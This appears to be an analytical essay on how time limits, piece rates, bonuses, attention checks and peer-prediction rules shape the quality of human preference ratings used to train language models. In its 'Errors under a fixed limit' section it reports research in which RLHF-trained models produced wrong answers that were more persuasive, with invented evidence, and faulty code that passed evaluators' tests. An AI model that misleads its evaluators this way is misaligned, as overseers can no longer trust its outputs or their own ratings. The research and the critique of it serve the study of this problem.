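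A person who reads r words a minute takes 2W/r minutes to read two answers of W words each. A limit of T minutes leaves T − 2W/r minutes for reading the prompt, checking facts and deciding. At 240 words a minute, no time is left once each answer reaches 120 × T words, or 360 words with a three-minute limit.

| Words in each answer | Time to read both | Left from 3 minutes | Left from 15 minutes |
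|---|---|---|---|
| 136 (average in de Langis and colleagues) | 1.1 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| 360 | 3.0 minutes | None | 12.0 minutes |
| 500 | 4.2 minutes | None; 1.2 minutes short | 10.8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8.3 minutes | None; 5.3 minutes short | 6.7 minutes |

People also skip text when they have plenty of time. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, half of the pairs differed in length by about 600 words or more, and the excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, so the three documents in a set probably totaled 4,000 words or more. Reading them in full would take over a quarter of an hour, but three comparisons at the median pace took less than six minutes.

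Skipping text is risky when one answer contains an error further down. An annotator can judge how smoothly an answer reads from a few sentences, but has to reach the error to count it against the answer. A tight time limit could therefore increase the influence of fluency simply because annotators see less of the competing evidence. This is the situation in which the parallel constraint satisfaction model predicts an effect of time pressure, but nobody has tested that prediction with preference annotation.

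### Limits on commercial projects

Most public information about imposed time limits comes from workers and from documents they have shared with journalists. In 2023, Bloomberg reported on contract workers who checked answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot. The workers sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according to Popular Science's summary of that reporting, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. In one task, they received a user's question, Bard's answer and several AI-generated sentences with their sources.

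In three minutes, a worker could read about 720 words, which is enough for a short answer but leaves little time to consult a source. Some answers needed checking, because workers without specific expertise had to assess subjects from medication doses to state laws, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by OSnews. In May 2023, a worker for the contractor Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to Slashdot.

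The Guardian interviewed ten of Google's AI trainers in 2025, and they also described tightening deadlines. One rater at the contractor GlobalLogic said her limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more, according to the passage reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025).

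Halving a time limit cuts the time left for checking by more than half, because reading takes as long as before. After reading two 500-word responses, a rater would have had about 26 minutes left under the old limit and 11 under the new one, a cut of nearly 60%. Eleven minutes may be enough to check a recipe but not a page of medical claims.

Complaints about time extend beyond one project. In a survey by the CWA, a US communications workers' union, more than half of the data workers who received an estimated time for their tasks said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey also found that 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. If the same people lack both time and knowledge, giving them more time may not help much. However, the survey records workers' opinions, and a union may hear more from dissatisfied workers.

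It is also unclear how much these ratings affect the models. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". But Slashdot describes a Wired report that GlobalLogic seemed to be using human ratings to train a system to rate responses automatically. Such a system could learn any bias that haste had introduced into the ratings.

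These reports establish that some raters worked under limits of minutes and that many of them felt rushed. None compares ratings from before and after a limit changed, so they do not establish that the limits changed which answers raters preferred. The reports about Google's raters date from 2023 and 2025, and conditions may have changed since.

### Errors under a fixed limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people make mistakes under time limits of this length. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward based on human judgments. The researchers wanted to know whether this training makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect.

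In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. Before choosing, they saw which answer the model had chosen and its argument. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the passage questions, the researchers trained models with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers.

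| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Passage questions, general reward | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate after RLHF. Evaluators put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes for passage questions both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs afterward (558 seconds, up from 540).

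The limits were the same before and after RLHF, so the increase in errors does not show what time pressure adds. The three-minute limit seems to have made the passage questions very hard. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, and someone reading at 240 words a minute would get through only a fifth of that in the time allowed. Even before RLHF, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But Wen and colleagues had no group with more time. Such a group would show how many errors came from the limit, and whether extra time protects people from the more persuasive outputs in particular.

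After RLHF, evaluators accepted more incorrect programs even though these programs were less readable, with more complex logic and fewer separate, named functions. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. For the passage questions, the model's arguments became more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. This may have made the arguments easier to follow, but their content also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of fluency.

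The evaluators had a financial reason to be accurate. They earned $3 for each correct judgment of a passage question and $1.50 for each incorrect one. For programs, the payment also depended on the evaluator's stated confidence.

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Payment if right | Payment if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

This scheme rewarded overconfidence. Someone whose verdict had a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of $5 by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged unsure answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. Errors rose despite the bonuses, but everyone could earn them, so the study cannot show whether people would have done worse without them.

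Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the original code and found that training cut off most of each passage. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

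Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the general reward, this time giving it and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model. They report on ICLR Blogposts that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. Accuracy barely improved when they kept the newer model but restored the shortened passages, so access to the full text accounted for much of the gain.

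The critique by Chandna and colleagues weakens the claim that normal training teaches models to mislead people. It has less bearing on human judgment under a time limit, because they did not repeat the human study. Evaluators with three minutes accepted the misleading arguments more often, whatever caused the model to produce them.

### Does more time improve judgments?

The most direct way to test the effect of time limits is to impose different limits on the same task. Maddalena and colleagues did this in 2016 with crowdworkers judging whether documents were relevant to a search, and found that time limits did little harm to the quality of judgments. Relevance may be unusually easy to judge quickly, since a title or a few matching phrases can reveal a document's topic. Comparing two answers on the same topic often requires finding an error or omission, which could be anywhere in the text.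 The finding also doesn't show whether time limits made the crowdworkers rely more on fluency.

Yang and colleagues compared lawyers' faster and slower work on a task closer to preference annotation, but they did not control how long the lawyers took. They split the completed tasks at the median time. Lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality in 64.9% of comparisons in the faster half and 70.8% in the slower half. However, when the researchers combined the choices into a ranking for each task, the rankings matched the intended order almost equally well in both halves (average correlations of 0.70 and 0.72).

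The six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Across all 1,530 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the lawyers' success rate runs from 62.2% to 71.5%, and the estimate for each half is less precise. The fast and slow halves may also contain different mixes of lawyers. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the higher-quality document 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. If the most experienced lawyers also worked faster, the difference between the halves would partly reflect experience.

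A higher success rate does not necessarily mean more careful reading, because the better document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker document in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one, then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The share of choices favouring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

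They estimated the role of length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it. Making the weaker document the longer one then removes that help and adds an equal penalty, so length's contribution to the original rate is half of the 26.7-point drop, or 13.3 points. That rate was 20.3 points above chance, so about two thirds of the lawyers' apparent success was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, since a longer legal document can cover more issues. The new versions may also have differed in quality.

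The slower lawyers may therefore have done better because they read more closely or because they gave more weight to length. Yang and colleagues suggest that simple cues such as length may also partly explain why comparisons took so little time. Length is a different cue from fluency, though, and a preference for long documents could even favor ones that are harder to read.

The same dataset could provide initial evidence about fluency. Yang and colleagues predicted the lawyers' choices from surface features alone, including word count, sentence length and standard readability scores. The predictions scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That score does not separate the effect of readability from that of length, but researchers could estimate the weight of each in fast and slow comparisons. Easy choices also tend to be fast, so any difference between fast and slow comparisons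 would need to be confirmed in an experiment with assigned time limits.

### Inconsistent ratings

If haste makes annotators less careful, it should also make their ratings less consistent, but ratings can be inconsistent without any sign of haste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once.

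In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of very similar items. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Of 281 pairs of ratings for prompts that the researchers considered equivalent despite different wording, 29% were more than 15 points apart.

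In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, so the inconsistencies were not just random noise around the same average. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If time pressure made people less consistent, it might therefore also shift the average rating, but the data do not show that it does, because people who are habitually inconsistent may differ from people who are temporarily rushed.

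Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages snap judgments, but they did not test this, since neither of their analyses compares people who had different amounts of time. Their advice to review unusually fast annotations is also untested, but reviewing them is safer than deleting them automatically, because fast answers to easy pairs may be among the most reliable.

Direct comparisons can be inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. People who picked their usual favourite four times out of five on each occasion, and never switched to a tie, would be expected to repeat their choice 68% of the time.

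An experiment on time pressure needs a baseline for how often annotators reverse their choices when they aren't rushed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators reversed about a third of their choices when they saw the same pairs again, and the researchers report no time limit on individual judgments. A similar rate among rushed annotators would not by itself show that haste caused the reversals. Repeating some pairs in both a rushed and an unhurried group would show how much inconsistency haste adds. The changed choices would also have to favour the more fluent answer to show that haste increases reliance on fluency.

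### Long sessions

Annotators may also become less careful as a session goes on, even if each judgment has a generous time limit. Recent preference studies reveal little about this because their participants do much less work than full-time annotators. Participants in the study by de Langis and colleagues judged ten pairs each. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used sessions of about 30 minutes. At the average pace in *PERSONAJUDGE*, someone working for seven hours would make about 440 comparisons.

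The *PERSONAJUDGE* annotators made more comparisons, 100 per dataset, but they worked in batches of ten and could take a break after any batch. Explaining each choice added four to five minutes on average, so a batch took nearly an hour of work. The researchers allowed breaks because the explanations were mentally demanding. They did not measure fatigue, and they recommend that future studies add a formal workload survey.

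In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, the average lawyer completed about 20 tasks and spent nearly five hours on them. Each lawyer received the tasks in a random order, so the later tasks should not have been harder on average. Comparing each lawyer's early and late judgments in the existing records would therefore give some indication of whether quality declined. The comparison would have to allow for skipped tasks and breaks. The longest recorded time for a single evaluation was more than two days, so at least one lawyer must have taken a break during it.

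Annotators who get faster during a session may be tired, or they may have learned the task. Fatigue would be a better explanation if they also made more errors and if both changes disappeared after a break. To show that tired annotators also rely more on how easy or familiar a text is, researchers would need to estimate the weight of typicality relative to quality, the same measure as for time limits, early and late in a session. Randomly assigning breaks would help separate tiredness from practice, because two groups could judge the same number of pairs with different amounts of rest.

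## Piece rates, hourly pay and accuracy bonuses

Annotators can be under time pressure even without a time limit. Under a piece rate, a fixed payment per completed item, they earn less per hour if they work slowly. At $0.50 per comparison, someone who spends two minutes reading each one carefully earns $15 an hour, while someone who spends one minute earns $30.

The table compares this piece rate with $15 an hour, and with $15 an hour under a cap that pays for at most two minutes per item.

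| Time per item | Earnings per hour at $0.50 per item | Earnings per hour at $15 an hour | Earnings per hour at $15 an hour, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| 2 minutes | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| 3 minutes | $10 | $15 | $10 |

Hourly pay removes the reward for speed but does not reward care, and a company may struggle to tell a careful annotator from an idle one. A cap on paid time per item limits how much the company pays for idleness. The cap does not affect quick items, but it acts like a piece rate on long ones, which are the most likely to need checking. Two 500-word answers take about 4.2 minutes to read, so an annotator who reads both in full under this cap earns about $7 an hour. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), a study of contradictions between reviews of scientific papers, paid annotators for their time because the reviews varied so much in length and difficulty.

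Refusing to pay for bad work does little to deter hurrying at these rates. Even if the company accepts all two-minute work, it would have to reject more than half of the one-minute work before workers earned less by hurrying.

A bonus for each correct answer still rewards hurrying, because it is also a piece rate. Suppose annotators earn $0.50 per item plus $0.20 for each correct answer, and are right 65% of the time after one minute and 75% after two. They earn $37.80 an hour if they spend one minute per item and $19.50 if they spend two. A larger bonus would not reverse this. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so extra care can at most double the number of correct answers per item, which would only offset completing half as many items.

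A bonus based on the share of correct answers is better. Suppose annotators who get at least 70% right earn an extra $6 an hour. On hourly pay, careful annotators now earn $21 an hour and hasty ones $15. On the piece rate, careful annotators also earn $21, but hasty ones still earn $30. These figures assume that there is always another item to do and that annotators care only about money, so they show the direction of the incentive rather than what people will do.

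### Experiments on crowd pay

Most evidence on pay and quality comes from crowdsourcing platforms, where people choose small online tasks at a posted price. Mason and Watts (2009) ran two experiments on one, Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. People who earned more thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. The form of payment mattered more. A quota system, which pays for completing a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

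Another possible reason why higher pay did not help is that raising a piece rate from $0.50 to $1 doubles earnings at every speed, so someone who works twice as fast still earns twice as much.

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for a content-analysis task. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports that the fourteen schemes in that study made little difference to quality. The bonuses were tiny, at $0.03 on top of $0.30. Of the four schemes that linked pay to performance, only the one that penalized workers whose answers disagreed with other people's had a reliable effect.

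Ho and colleagues wanted to explain why bonuses had helped in some studies but not in others. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 inserted typos, for a basic payment of $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Those offered this bonus found an average of 1.3 more typos than workers with no bonus (p = .042). Workers who received the extra dollar regardless of performance also found 1.3 more, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.97 for those who had to earn it.

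When the researchers guaranteed the basic payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. Ho and colleagues suggested that people treat even a flat payment as partly dependent on performance, because customers can reject poor work. They thought this could also explain why higher flat pay improved quality in their study but not in earlier ones. That explanation seems incomplete, because the published differences imply that the unconditional dollar raised the number of typos found by about 1.5 even when the basic payment was guaranteed and workers had little reason to fear rejection.

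In a further experiment with 451 workers, a $0.05 bonus made little or no difference, but workers found 1.4 more typos for each additional dollar of bonus. This may explain why Shaw and colleagues saw so little effect.

The effect of bonuses also depended on the task. They helped people spot differences between images, but had no clear effect on how well 220 people transcribed handwriting or 400 people transcribed accented speech. Ho and colleagues found that, among workers without a bonus, those who spent longer proofreading or comparing images did better. Each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found. Workers who spent longer on transcription did not do reliably better. The researchers concluded that bonuses help only when extra effort improves the work, which fits the laboratory finding that money does little to help people who cannot work out the answer.

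They recommend a pilot at flat pay to see whether slower workers do better. For preference annotation, this probably varies by item. Extra effort can expose a false citation, but it may not help annotators choose between two good jokes. A pilot should also measure typicality bias, because people who find more errors do not necessarily rely less on fluency.

### Checking preference annotators

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned preference annotators to a piece rate or hourly pay. The closest recent test, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), examines a bonus for passing hidden checks. These checks, called golden questions, are items with a known answer that a company mixes in with the real work.

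The researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, to choose the safer of two AI responses in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic payment. The golden questions looked like ordinary pairs for half of the participants and contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1" for the rest.

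| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other pairs, if passed | Accuracy on other pairs, if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that realistic questions identify good annotators better. That is plausible, but the gap is only four points wider than with instructions, and chance could easily produce that difference with 45 people per version and seven other pairs each. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

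The method for choosing golden questions could also preserve a bias that annotators share with the reward model. Liu and colleagues used pairs for which a reward model was almost certain which answer was better. If that model has learned to favour familiar text, the better answer in those pairs may also be the more familiar one, and an annotator who judges by ease of reading would pass. To catch such annotators, a company needs golden questions in which the better answer is harder to read or less typical.

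Repeating questions does not detect reliance on fluency either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether annotators answer a repeated question the same way, because there is usually no true label to compare their answers with. In its model, careless annotators choose at random, but someone who always picks the more fluent answer would be perfectly consistent and pass the check.

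### Paying for agreement

In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and they often disagreed about which was better. Preferences like these can differ without anyone being wrong, so a company that wants to pay annotators for quality has no correct answer to check their judgments against. It may reward agreement with other annotators instead.

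A bonus for agreeing with other annotators can exaggerate a preference that most of them already have. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer the more familiar of two answers. Someone in the other 30% has a 30% chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague by answering honestly, and a 70% chance by choosing the familiar answer. If enough of them switch to raise the recorded share to 95%, a reward model fitted to those choices will put the familiar answer 2.9 points ahead instead of 0.8.

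Annotators can also save effort by relying on the same cue. In the next example, careful readers identify the better answer 70% of the time, people who go by familiarity pick the more familiar answer 90% of the time, and an answer's quality is unrelated to its familiarity. The table gives the chance that an annotator agrees with a colleague.

| | Colleague reads carefully | Colleague goes by familiarity |
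|---|---|---|
| Annotator reads carefully | 58% | 50% |
| Annotator goes by familiarity | 50% | 82% |

If everyone reads carefully, a careful reader earns slightly more per item than someone who goes by familiarity, but needs more time. Annotators agree far more often if they all go by familiarity, and anyone who then starts reading carefully loses money. They can agree this way without planning to, because they only need to notice the same cue.

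Discarding disagreement can have a similar effect without any bonus. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings per pair of answers, from −3 if the first was much better to 3 if the second was. They kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those were more than two points apart. Ratings of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2 average 0.4, which rounds to a tie. After filtering, only 2, 2 and 1 remain, and the recorded preference is 2. This removes careless ratings, but also those of anyone who noticed a flaw that the majority missed. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that excluding items with high disagreement can remove genuinely complex cases.

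### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is an attempt to reward honesty without knowing the right answer. Its payment rules compare people's reports so that each person expects to earn the most by being honest, provided others are honest too.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes an early version, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% choose a minority answer when the group predicted 20%, that answer scores well. People who hold a minority view therefore have no reason to hide it.

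Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a rule for scoring comparisons that needs no predictions. For example, Ana prefers answer A to answer B, Ben compares C with B, and Carl compares C with A. Ana gains a point if Ben prefers C and loses one if he prefers B. She also gains a point if Carl prefers A and loses one if he prefers C. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A, so Ana should expect to come out ahead by reporting honestly.

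However, the proof assumes that each person forms only one impression of each pair. People may also form an impression that takes little effort, such as one based on an essay's length or formatting. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that in this case no payment rule can guarantee that honest, careful reports pay everyone best without trusted evaluations or advance knowledge of how people's impressions are distributed. Reports based on the easier cue can pay more because people agree about it more often.

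The rule by Chen and colleagues has this weakness too. Suppose the three answers have independent random rankings for quality and familiarity, and people judge quality correctly 70% of the time and familiarity 90% of the time. People would earn an average of 0.11 points per comparison if everyone reports quality, and 0.43 if everyone reports familiarity.

Peer prediction also cannot correct a bias that people hold sincerely. An annotator who believes the smoother answer is better, without realizing why, is being honest when they choose it, so the bias would remain even under a rule that made everyone truthful.

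*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proposes separating careful judgments from superficial impressions by assuming that careful people know what careless ones would say and so could report both. A careful grader can probably guess the mark someone would give an essay after a quick glance. It is less clear that annotators could predict how fluency would affect a careless judgment, since people tend to underestimate its influence on their own.

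Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method. Trusted evaluators judge a random sample of items, and annotators earn a reward for agreeing with them on those items and a fixed payment on the rest. In their analysis, this gives stronger incentives with fewer trusted judgments than combining such checks with peer prediction. It would discourage annotators from relying on familiarity only if the trusted evaluators did not rely on it themselves, so the evaluators would need plenty of time and, ideally, a way to verify the answers.

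Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the guarantees of earlier peer-prediction rules can fail when pay does not rise in proportion to the score, as with a bonus for passing a threshold. They propose a rule that avoids this. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends such guarantees to rankings. Yu tested the rule on simulated data and an existing dataset of sushi preferences, and Chen and colleagues used existing data on sushi and music, so neither experiment shows how paid annotators would respond.

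### How current projects pay and check annotators

Reported pay varies widely. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for search systems, paid annotators $7 an hour. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) paid 428 people $16 an hour to compare AI-generated interfaces. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers recruited through the data company Snorkel AI typically earned $100 to $150 an hour, while those from law firms took part pro bono, without extra pay.

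An hourly figure does not always mean hourly pay. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), Mechanical Turk workers earned an average of $8.23 an hour for choosing between pairs of answers. Tasks on that platform have a posted price, so they were probably paid per task, and faster workers would have earned more per hour. *ReportLogic* (2026) explicitly paid per item, at about $28 for comparing two long research reports. That is generous for half an hour's work, but an annotator who finishes in 15 minutes still doubles their hourly earnings.

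Bonuses are common in a neighbouring field, research on how people make decisions with AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers in that field. Of the 88 that described their payments, 47 combined basic pay with a bonus. *MRMR* adjusted pay by about 10% for quality, as judged by independent validators. The bonuses that made little difference in the crowd experiments were also about 10% of basic pay, so an adjustment of that size may not change much.

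Most checks on annotators fall short of the accountability that Lerner and Tetlock recommended, in which people expect from the start to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience. *PlaylistEval* made 10% of its items trivial attention checks and discarded the work of anyone who failed. Workers passed all 40 checks, but they may have all been careful or the checks may have been too easy to catch those who weren't. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* recruited people with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 90%. This excludes people whose work customers often rejected, but doesn't require anyone to explain their judgments.

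Timers and logs of response times provide even less accountability. Suspiciously fast judgments can show up in a log, but annotators who know about it can wait before answering. A timer that cuts off slow work adds pressure to hurry.

Wang and colleagues required annotators to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words, encouraged them to check claims online and banned them from using language models. Having to give a reason could make people look for one before they choose. But they can also choose first and justify the choice afterwards, and "clearer and easier to follow" is an acceptable reason for preferring fluent text. The requirement is more likely to help if annotators expect a knowledgeable reviewer to ask what they checked.

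Optional justifications put much less pressure on annotators. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, annotators submitted only 112 comments, about one for every four pairs they read.

Audits can also examine how people reached a judgment. In *ReportLogic*, three annotators compared each pair of reports using the same criteria, and the team resolved disputes by recording which criteria had decided them. However, an audit limited to disagreements will miss any bias that all the annotators share, because they will agree on the more familiar answer. Reviewers might find such a bias by also auditing a random sample of unanimous choices.
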